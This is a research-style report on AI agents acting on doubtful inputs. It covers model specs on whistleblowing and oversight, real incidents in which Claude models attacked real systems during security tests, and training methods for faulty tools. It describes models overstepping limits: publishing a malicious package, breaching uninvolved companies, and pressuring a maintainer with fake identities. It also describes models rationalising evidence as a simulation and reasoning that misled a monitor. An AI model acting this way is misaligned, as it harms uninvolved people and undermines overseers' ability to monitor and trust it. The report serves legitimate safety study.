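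The guidance on whistleblowing is close to a strict rule. Anthropic thinks it could be acceptable in principle for Claude to report severe misconduct to an appropriate outside party after exhausting its other options. For now, though, it wants Claude to basically rule out unauthorised reporting. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling reports from an AI. Anthropic usually prefers judgement to rules, but a rule makes sense here because it doubts Claude's judgement about when to report.

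As an exception, Claude can report a certain kind of concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to permit this has told Claude it may. A company could therefore set up the reviewer from the example without conflicting with the constitution.

### OpenAI's Model Spec after October 2026

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the Spec, a model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

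OpenAI's Model Spec uses a chain of command to rank instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The previous version, *Model Spec* (2025), gave quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default, so a model was supposed to treat any instruction inside them as information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The new version also lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk.

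A rule against obeying instructions found in inputs protects a model from a web page that contains the instruction "email this file to the following address". It does much less against a forged memo that contains only a false claim, because the model can follow the rule and still believe the memo. To guard against the memo, the model has to judge how reliable its source is. Anthropic's comparison of programming tools with low-quality websites addresses that more directly.

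OpenAI has made one rule about side effects stricter and loosened another. A model should now treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. This rule sits at the highest level, which users and developers can't override. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects, when the direct effects of an action matter at least as much. The accusation in a whistleblowing email, for example, is the email's purpose, not a side effect. OpenAI has also moved the separate principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects down to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, but also reports a Claude model's opinion that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

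A model should ask when it needs clarification, or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model replaces the person's judgement with its own. A model may tell users that they are about to make a mistake, but the decision remains theirs. It also may not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

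A new section on oversight requires models to stay correctable. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), they should reveal errors and risks and must not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that models should flag evidence that oversight has been compromised, and any disagreement with people's decisions.

The 2025 version of the Spec listed acting as an enforcer of law or morality among the goals a model must not adopt for itself, and gave whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. Mowshowitz describes the new Spec as similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and none of the changes he discusses suggests that models have more freedom to report wrongdoing.

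All of this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It tested models against an earlier version of the spec and found that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Those tests cover tone and personality as well as safety, so GPT-5.4 Thinking's 13% failure rate may have little to do with doubtful evidence.

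### Where the two sets of rules differ

| Situation | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| A document contains instructions | Treat them as information | Treat them as information |
| A document makes a doubtful claim | Trust it according to the source | Be honest about uncertainty |
| The model objects to a task | Raise concerns, propose an alternative, or decline openly | Warn the person, flag the disagreement, leave the decision to them |
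| The model wants to tell outsiders | Ruled out for now without authorisation | Not a goal the model may adopt (2025 version) |

Both companies would rather a model escalate a concern than silently override people, for partly different reasons. Anthropic stresses what Claude can't know, so its argument weakens as models gain better information and judgement, and it says the ban is for now. OpenAI puts more weight on who should decide. In its view, a model that privately chose what was best for someone would undermine that person's agency even if it chose correctly, so greater accuracy alone would not remove the objection.

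This could matter in a few years. If testing showed that a model's accusations were right 99% of the time, Anthropic would lose one of its three reasons for the ban. OpenAI's argument would still fully apply to a user's own choices, such as sending an angry email. It is less persuasive when the user chooses to falsify a drug trial, because the patients who would take the drug also have agency but no place in the chain of command.

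### When nobody answers, or the suspect is in charge

Suppose an agent is preparing trial data for submission at 6:00. At 2:00 it finds the email about the 19 events, and it gets no reply when it asks about them. Anthropic suggests finding a way to ask a person, keeping choices reversible and working productively in the meantime. The agent could finish the rest of the submission, save an untouched copy of the table and hold off on the final step.

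Neither company says how long the agent should wait, or what to do if the delay causes harm. A late submission might delay the company by a few days, or it might keep a useful drug from patients for months. The operator knows which, and could write into the prompt what the agent should do if nobody answers by the deadline. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that agents often have to fill in details that their instructions leave out, but a choice like this is too important to leave to the agents.

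*I must delete the evidence* presents a harder case, because the chief executive giving the orders is the suspect. If the agent tells the chief executive that it has found evidence of violence, it may warn the culprit and endanger a witness. It can still refuse to delete anything. Anthropic's allowance for declining without giving reasons helps here, because the agent can refuse openly without revealing its suspicion. OpenAI's preference for flagging disagreement is harder to apply, since the obvious person to tell is the one who gave the instruction.

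Anthropic addresses the extreme case. If Claude has strong evidence that the people who are supposed to oversee it have been displaced, for example because someone has stolen the model, it should stop helping and become passive, but it still shouldn't deceive, sabotage or resist being shut down. A corrupt chief executive at a client company is a much more ordinary problem, and passivity would not help the employee who sent the distress signal.

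A dishonest reviewer also changes the earlier arithmetic. If the reviewer is implicated in a quarter of the real cases and suppresses them, only 540 of the 1,000 crimes are forwarded instead of 720. Direct reporting is then better once a missed crime is about 32 times as bad as a false accusation, rather than 105 times. The Petri models that reported more often when leaders were complicit were therefore responding to a relevant factor.

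Companies have long faced this problem with human employees. In the United States, the audit committee of a listed company must provide a confidential way for staff to report doubtful accounting, so that they can complain about the finance director without going through that person. An operator could give an agent access to the same channel. Anthropic's exception for designated channels would allow Claude to use it, and under OpenAI's chain of command a developer could presumably instruct a model to do so, since the model would then be following an instruction rather than its own goal.

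Somebody has to set up that channel before the agent finds anything, and a chief executive who plans to commit fraud has no reason to. Users who work alone may have no audit committee. The developer could receive reports when there is no one else to report to, but it would then be reading its customers' confidential documents because of suspicions that are wrong 93% of the time in the first row of the example.

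## Models that took the real internet for a simulation

During security tests in 2026, four Claude models broke into the computers of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. Their prompts falsely said that they had no internet access, and the results of the models' commands kept showing otherwise. The faulty input was the prompt, which an agent usually has the most reason to trust. Two of the models explained the conflicting results by deciding that the internet they had reached was a simulation.

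### The exercise and its false prompt

All four models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test in computer security. The model receives a fictional scenario and a target machine, and has to break into the machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. The exercise doesn't specify how. Developers run such tests before releasing a model to measure how well it can hack, and they switch off the safeguards that would block it from hacking.

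Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed the first three incidents. Anthropic had begun reviewing its test runs after OpenAI reported that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In six of 141,006 runs, Anthropic found that a Claude model had broken into real systems. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left a connection open. The prompts set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

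That search missed some transcripts. On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. It also described a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

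| Model | What blocked the intended task | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | Entered an outside party's machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and copied and changed user records | The company's system stopped responding |
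| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing, but it chose a route through a public website | Published a malicious software package, then used one victim's credentials to enter a database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised the company and stopped |

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that download new packages to scan them.

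### Operational failure or biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how reliably the models act as intended. It had told the models that they had no internet access and instructed them to attack something, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Test environments often include realistic details, so a realistic target doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that its newest model, the research model, stopped after recognising a real company.

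By September, Anthropic had changed its view and saw two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is already doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. It still found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done.

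The two accounts lead to different predictions. If a model was simply mistaken, it should have interpreted each piece of evidence about as well as anyone else with the same information, and stronger evidence should have changed its behavior. Anthropic tested both of these predictions.

### The same evidence, in and out of context

At action 81 of about 1,880, Mythos 5 noted that PyPI's protection against automated registration "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on the real world. It then wrongly concluded, with fair confidence, that the internet was simulated, and carried on.

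Anthropic's researchers showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output from the run, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled an output as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the remaining 27%.

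Some of this gap has an innocent explanation. The researchers asked the separate instances a direct question, which nobody asked during the run. But when the model took a side during the run, it chose "simulated" more than 98% of the time. The separate instances also weren't told that there was no internet access, as the model was in its prompt. Being told this was a good reason to think a simulation more likely overall, but it didn't change whether a particular output was evidence for or against one. The model could still have written that a certificate looked genuine.

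The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though its evidence that the internet was real had grown.

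Its answers also depended on who would read them, although the audience is not evidence of whether PyPI is real. When the question came as a private note that the operators would not see, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise.

### Stronger evidence changed its words but not its actions

The researchers used resampling to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5. They edited what the model had seen just before it committed to its plan, adding either signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a fake one, and then re-ran it from that point.

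With the signs of a real system, the model said its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11% without them. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. In one replay, the model wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and said it was "proceeding regardless".

A single unambiguous line in the tool output worked much better. When it stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package. So the model was not indifferent to attacking real systems, but it behaved as if it could continue until somebody proved that they were real.

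The timing of instructions also mattered. The researchers inserted a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next step, 55% after one more turn of its own activity, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Anthropic calls this decline a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7.

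Models often give most weight to the latest message, so the distance between the message and the decision may by itself account for part of the decline. The researchers could test this by putting three turns of unrelated text between the two. Either way, an operator can't rely on a scope limit that appears only once, at the start of a run lasting 10 to 34 hours. The software running the agent could repeat the limit each time before the agent contacts a new system.

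### A model that investigated and still got it wrong

Unlike Mythos 5, the research model tested whether the internet was real. After its target shut down, it used about 50,000 tokens on experiments and deliberation, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

The evidence was mixed. Security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public file store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model leaned towards simulation, labelling 38% of the evidence as simulated, 31% as real and 24% as ambiguous, and taking no position on the rest. A separate instance that saw the items one at a time judged 66% to be signs of the real internet. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model concluded "simulation" 75% of the time, so the original conclusion was not a one-off.

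The model then decided that neighbouring machines on the network were targets for other competitors. It attacked several and got into one, which belonged to a real company. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the company's name, declared it out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic had welcomed this in July as a sign that newer models might behave better, but the replays make it look more like luck. When the researchers re-ran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending in a stop, the model would have had a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. If the same history kept leading it to the same decision, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

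Allowing the model to quit had a much larger effect. The researchers changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if its environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. In replays that started when the model discovered that its target was down, it always quit within four turns. It quit within ten turns in only 40% of the replays that started later, when it was debating whether the internet was real.

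The original task gave the model no such way to stop. When the model saw only unambiguous evidence that a system was real, it never attacked that system, but it always began searching for another, simulated target. A model that has to keep searching will eventually find a real system that it can mistake for a simulated one.

### Opus 4.7 knew the company was real

Opus 4.7 didn't mistake the internet for a simulation. Its reasoning described a real website with real users, and when the researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time. It said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. It usually justified this by saying that the company had an arrangement with the organisers, since the company was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target.

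The researchers edited the transcript to find out which belief the attack depended on.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which the model accessed the real system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The model already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large one. Even in the 23% of replays where it ignored the notice, it mostly just read pages or data.

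Questions about who owned the system or who had authorised the attack appeared in the model's reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. An agent can correctly identify what it is dealing with and still act on a false assumption about what it is allowed to do, so it needs to check both.

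### Eight attempts to give up

The early version of Opus 4.6 assigned its target another machine's network address, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It recognised this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's test software. It tried again seven times during the run.

Between those attempts it kept looking for the flag, and eventually entered an outside party's machine. It never called the environment a simulation, but 87% of its reasoning passages described its targets as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody unrelated. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others and considers it less worrying, largely because the model tried to stop.

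The model was right to give up, but the test software didn't act on its request. If it had, the run would probably have ended before the model reached anyone else's machine. The model is still responsible for what it did next, because an agent can stop taking actions even when it can't end the run.

### How the simulation grew to fit the evidence

Mythos 5 and the research model both started with the reasonable belief that they were in a small test network. When they found evidence that didn't fit, they assumed the simulation was larger than they had thought. After finding many genuine internet domains, Mythos 5 described "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security scanners installed its package, it assumed they were scripted actors. It also took the year 2026 as a sign that the environment was staged, much as Gemini 3 had refused to believe that the year was 2025. The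 research model came to believe that it was in a copy of the whole internet, and then supposed that there were other competitors to explain its neighbours.

Each of these explanations was possible, but the models didn't consider the combined strength of the evidence they had explained away. As with the zero counts from the customer database, each independent sign multiplies the odds. The multiplier here is the sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the sign is on the real internet as in a simulation. Suppose a prompt's claim of no internet access is false in 1 run out of 100, and simulations are so good that each sign is only 1.5 times as likely on the real internet. One such sign barely changes the odds, but 20 are nearly conclusive evidence that the internet is real. The last column shows what happens if the model instead treats each sign as slight evidence of a simulation,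 with a ratio of 0.9.

| Signs seen | Probability that the internet is real, ratio 1.5 | Probability if the model misreads each sign, ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 82% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 97% | 0.1% |

A model that misreads the signs becomes more confident that it is in a simulation as the evidence against this accumulates. Mythos 5's answers to the researchers' questions showed a similar rise in confidence for most of its run.

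A fair objection to this calculation is that the signs may not be independent. One extremely good simulation would produce all of them together, just as one common-cause fault makes several sensors agree. Twenty signs could then provide little more evidence than one.

But a simulation that good is unlikely, and the calculation has to include that. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 simulated exercises contains a convincing copy of the internet. Once the model has seen enough signs to rule out an ordinary test network, either the prompt is wrong (initially 1% likely) or the model is inside one of the rare copies (initially about 0.1% likely). The probability that the internet is real is then 91%. Even if 1 exercise in 100 had such a copy, the probability would be about 50%.

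The models were justified in their initial confidence that they were in an ordinary test network. They stayed just as confident when they assumed that the simulation replicated the entire internet, which was far less likely to begin with. Each time they assumed a larger simulation, they should have become less sure that they were in one.

### Why a 5% chance was enough to stop

At action 81, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real outside infrastructure. It answered 5%. They pointed out that it had said it would not take this step against a real target, and asked why it was going ahead. The model replied that the 5% had been a lazy hedge and that the true figure was 1 to 2% or less. Across all cases where the researchers asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% and stopped or limited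 its actions in only 7%.

The model had received no new evidence between the two answers. The question only made clear that a 5% chance was inconsistent with carrying on, and the model resolved this by changing its probability estimate rather than its plan.

Lowering the estimate to 1% would not have justified the plan either. Under the threshold rule from the database example, carrying on at 5% makes sense only if attacking an uninvolved organisation is less than 19 times as bad as wasting a test run, and at 1% only if it is less than 99 times as bad. Anthropic can repeat a test run using some more computing time, while publishing malicious software can harm anyone who installs it. If the attack is 1,000 times as bad, the model should stop at any probability above about 0.1%.

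This low threshold still allows capture-the-flag exercises. There is always a small chance that a target is real, but the organisers choose the named target and take responsibility for it, so it is much less likely to belong to a stranger. The calculation applies to systems that the model finds for itself. Mythos 5 also argued, correctly, that registering an account was not the harmful step. But each action has its own threshold, so the model should have repeated the calculation before it published anything.

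Opus 4.7 had an even weaker case for attacking. When the researchers asked it what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. At that probability, attacking is justified only if attacking a real company is less than three times as bad as stopping when the target is not one.

OpenAI's newer rule, that a model should treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, might not have helped here, because these prompts did tell the models otherwise. Such a rule also needs to cover what the model should do when its evidence contradicts what it was told.

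### Limits of the evidence, and outside investigations

Anthropic's argument that the model's reasoning was biased relies on methods with known weaknesses. A model's written reasoning doesn't include everything that affects its actions, and its answers to questions changed with the wording. In the replays, the model continued a transcript that already contained its earlier decisions, and in the longer replays another model invented the tool results. Language models graded most of the outputs. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons more than individual rates. For example, the gap between 90% and 40% in the reminder experiment is more reliable than either figure.

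Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted that its environment was simulated. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language gave a "this is real" signal in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated. But the tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. The evidence for bias is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that Mythos 5 knew the truth and concealed it.

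The stated reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when shown the reasoning and about 50% without it.

Anthropic published a redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 run and signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement ran for eight weeks and allowed an extension. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

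METR has published two related reviews. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It suspected that some worrying behaviours remained undetected and recommended deeper study of how models respond when they think they are being tested. By then, the early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into an outside party's machine, but Anthropic did not find out until August. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a report Anthropic wrote in August. It relied on that report alone, so it is not an independent check of the incidents.

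A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, provides better outside evidence. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026, 10 of which included unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

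UK AISI had enabled internet access on purpose to let the agents download tools, so an accidental connection can't explain their behaviour. Some prompts contained an error that made the task seem impossible within its intended scope, but UK AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the UK AISI challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar results, but they were most pronounced in Mythos 5. This supports Anthropic's September account over its July one, since a mistaken belief in a simulation can't excuse an attack that the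 model says would harm real people.

### When the model is right that it is in a simulation

To measure how common the behaviour is, researchers have to recreate it safely. Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

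In every harmful run of Anthropic's exercise, the model said that something about the situation was fake, and it was right. A model that attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation may be harmless in real use, but in this test it would behave the same as a dangerous model that calls any inconvenient environment a simulation. Anthropic's automated tester also tried to provoke misconduct, so misconduct was probably more frequent than it would be in a fixed exercise.

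Some details count against the harmless reading, at least for Mythos 5. In 24% of its harmful runs, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people it met as bots or actors. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says it is in one.

Anthropic also placed its newer models in the original transcripts, where most of the evidence came from the real internet. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back in every replay, while Mythos 5 held back in about 23%. But at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always went ahead. These replays lasted only one turn and began with another model's decisions, so they are a rough guide to how Opus 5 would act on its own.

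How well models can tell a test from real use depends on the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took records of their institute's everyday work with a coding agent and had a test system simulate the same kinds of task. They showed models one real record and one simulated one, and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Newer models may do better.

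The models more easily identified tests that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The researchers distinguish two possible clues. One is an unconvincing environment, such as a tool result that looks made up, which a better simulation can remove. The other is the task itself. A model may suspect a test because it suddenly has a chance to do something seriously wrong, which rarely happens in ordinary work. A real opportunity would arouse the same suspicion, so a model that relaxes its standards whenever it suspects a test would also relax them when the danger was real.

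## Training and testing agents on faulty inputs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. Training then makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. If every tool works during training, an agent that accepts each result at once never scores lower than one that checks, because a check can't improve the answer and lowers the score if shorter attempts earn more reward. Suppose a check lowers the reward by 0.02 and acting on a wrong value lowers it by 1. Checking then raises the average reward only if more than one check in 50 catches a fault, and none do when every tool works.

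Results in *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggest that training on working tools can also make an agent worse at coping with errors. In one part of the benchmark, the model's first tool call returns an error message, such as a timeout, and the model gets credit only if it then makes a correct call. The results include four versions of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

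| Further training on tool use | Correct when tools work | Correct after an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% |
| Imitating correct calls, clean tasks | 60% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning, clean tasks | 64% | 32% |
| Reinforcement learning, altered tasks | 64% | 41% |

The model trained only to imitate correct tool calls almost never recovered from errors. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks improved its performance when tools worked but made it slightly worse after an error. A 1.5-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. These faults are obvious, so the results concern recovery and provide little evidence about misplaced trust, but both problems can arise because training never includes faults.

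### Mixing faults into ordinary tasks

The last row of the table shows Zhou and colleagues' training method. Their benchmark alters tasks in 22 ways, each based on a reported software bug or a published study. Six of these are runtime errors. Of the other 16, some add typos or reword the request, while others add a second tool with the same name, or a tool whose name suggests a low price but whose description lists a higher one. The researchers trained the model on about 4,000 tasks altered in these 16 ways and rewarded it for choosing the right tool and parameters.

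Although the model saw no runtime errors in training, it handled them better than the version trained on clean tasks, failing 702 of these tests rather than 808. It gave up and replied only in text in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the other version, but made wrong calls in about 462, compared with 428. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model had become more persistent.

Persistence is the right response in this benchmark, even to errors that deny the agent access, because the error affects only the first call. Outside the benchmark, an "access denied" message is often accurate. An agent that has learned to treat it as a temporary fault may try to get past a deliberate limit.

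Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, added faults to longer tasks, such as handling a customer's return or a food delivery. A second language model made tools fail or return incomplete, misleading or redundant results, and made the simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. A third model set the reward by judging whether the agent had met the task's requirements.

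They found that too many faults can make training less effective. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with faults in every attempt completed 13% of delivery tasks with faults and 15% of those without, compared with 16% and 21% when it was trained with no faults. Their method therefore puts faults in at most half of the attempts, and makes the faults harder only once the model succeeds almost as often with them as without. It also compares each attempt only with others made under the same conditions. Otherwise, training could discourage a sensible choice because a tool failed during that attempt.

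*BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a third method, described below. The table gives the success rates for all three. "Before" refers to a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on clean tasks for the first two methods, and to the model before its robustness training for Bench2Robust. The figures for *Learning to Act under Noise* are averages over six kinds of task.

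| Method | Model | With faults, before and after | Clean tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Act under Noise* | Qwen3-8B | 22.1% to 25.9% | 28.6% to 29.9% |
| *Learning to Act under Noise* | Qwen3-32B | 27.5% to 32.1% | 35.9% to 37.7% |
| AgentRobustBench recipe | Qwen2.5-3B | 40.4% to 46.3% | 63.8% to 64.3% |
| Bench2Robust, training only | Qwen3-4B | 20.1% to 26.4% | 64.3% to 64.5% |
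| Bench2Robust, training and notes | Qwen3-4B | 20.1% to 40.8% | 64.3% to 63.9% |

None of the methods measurably reduced performance on clean tasks, which is encouraging because developers would hesitate to use training that made an agent worse on ordinary tasks. The gains from training alone are modest, at about 4 to 6 points. All the models are small compared with the leading models of late 2026, which may gain more or less.

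A higher success rate doesn't show that an agent has become better at judging its inputs. In retail tasks with faults, the 8-billion-parameter model trained by Chen, Cai and colleagues made 11.4 tool calls on average, compared with 13.9 before training. It may have stopped repeating useless calls or stopped checking its inputs.

### Retry, switch or stop

When faults occur at random, luck can look like good judgement. An agent that repeats every failed call seems skilful if the fault happens to clear, and an agent that sensibly tries again can still fail if it doesn't. Bench2Robust avoids this by fixing in advance what can work in each task:

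- The original path stays open, so retrying can succeed.
- One path is closed but an equivalent remains. For example, the agent can look up a product by name when the lookup by number is down.
- Every path is closed, so the agent should escalate.

Each call to an open tool also has a 40% chance of a fault, up to five per task. Six of the nine fault types are loud, including timeouts, server errors and rejected credentials. The three quiet types are missing data, outdated values and numbers that are wrong by 10% to 25%.

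Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 937 retail tasks. They also wrote notes for the agent's prompt. The notes listed alternative tools, gave rules such as retrying once before switching, and showed how often the agent had gone on to complete a task after each type of error in each tool. The researchers updated these figures after each test task. On 402 new tasks, the notes alone raised success from 20.1% to 36.9%, a bigger gain than training alone produced. An operator could write similar notes from an ordinary error log without retraining the model.

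The notes helped most with obvious faults. They raised success by 25 points on tasks with server errors but lowered it by 5 points on tasks with plausible wrong numbers. Adding the training raised success on the wrong-number tasks by 10.5 points. These results fit the earlier experiments, in which agents noticed error messages far more often than wrong values. A note about what to do after a fault doesn't help much if the agent hasn't noticed the fault. However, the researchers trained each model only once and don't claim to have identified the cause.

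In the simulation, a call that returns an error also never has any effect, so repeating it is always safe. A real payment can go through even though the confirmation times out, and an agent that repeats the call may pay twice. The agent should check the account before retrying, but this training gives it no reason to learn to do so.

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained agents to recover from tool failures by imitating examples. They took transcripts of agents at work, cut them off where a tool failed, and had GPT-5 write a sensible continuation. This produced more than 50,000 examples, on which they fine-tuned four openly available models. At run time, the agent also looks up the most similar failure in a list of about 55 and follows the recovery listed for it.

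One of the models, Gemma 12B, recovered from 24% of failures before this and 90% afterwards. False claims of success fell from 71% to 17% of failures, while the average task went from 2.1 steps to 3.2. On errors missing from the list, another model's recovery rate fell only from 96% to 93%. But without the lookup, Gemma's rate fell to 61% and Llama 8B's fell from 80% to 49%, so much of their ability to recover depended on the list. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, which makes the test less independent than one with real software.

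### No credit for stopping

Bench2Robust includes tasks in which the agent should stop, but its reward gives no credit for stopping. A completed task scores up to 1, with a deduction for long attempts. An uncompleted task scores at most 0.3, depending on the share of required actions the agent took. If an agent takes two of five required actions before the task becomes impossible to complete, it scores 0.12, whether it then reports the problem or invents a result.

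Chen, Nguyen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because it might teach the agent to stop too early. Their figures support this concern. In the final phase of training, every path is closed in a quarter of the tasks. If stopping earned a reward of 1 in those tasks, an agent that immediately gave up on every task would average 0.25. Before training, the model completed about 32% of solvable tasks when it had alternative tools, so always trying would earn it at most about 0.24, plus some partial credit. Lowering the reward for stopping to 0.5 would make giving up less attractive, because an agent that always stopped would then average only 0.125.

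### Anthropic's test for biased reasoning

Anthropic has trained models on tasks that reward stopping. After its models broke into real systems, it also developed a test of biased reasoning with 12 simulated scenarios, including one that tempts the model to publish a malicious software package. Anthropic ran each scenario five times per model, and another model graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

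| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seven models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.8 | 4.5 to 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 |

Opus 5's score improved during reinforcement learning, from 4.4 early on to 1.9 midway and 1.7 late. Mythos 5.1 was already at 1.9 early on and ended at 1.6. Anthropic did not track biased reasoning while training these models, so the improvement was a side effect of other changes.

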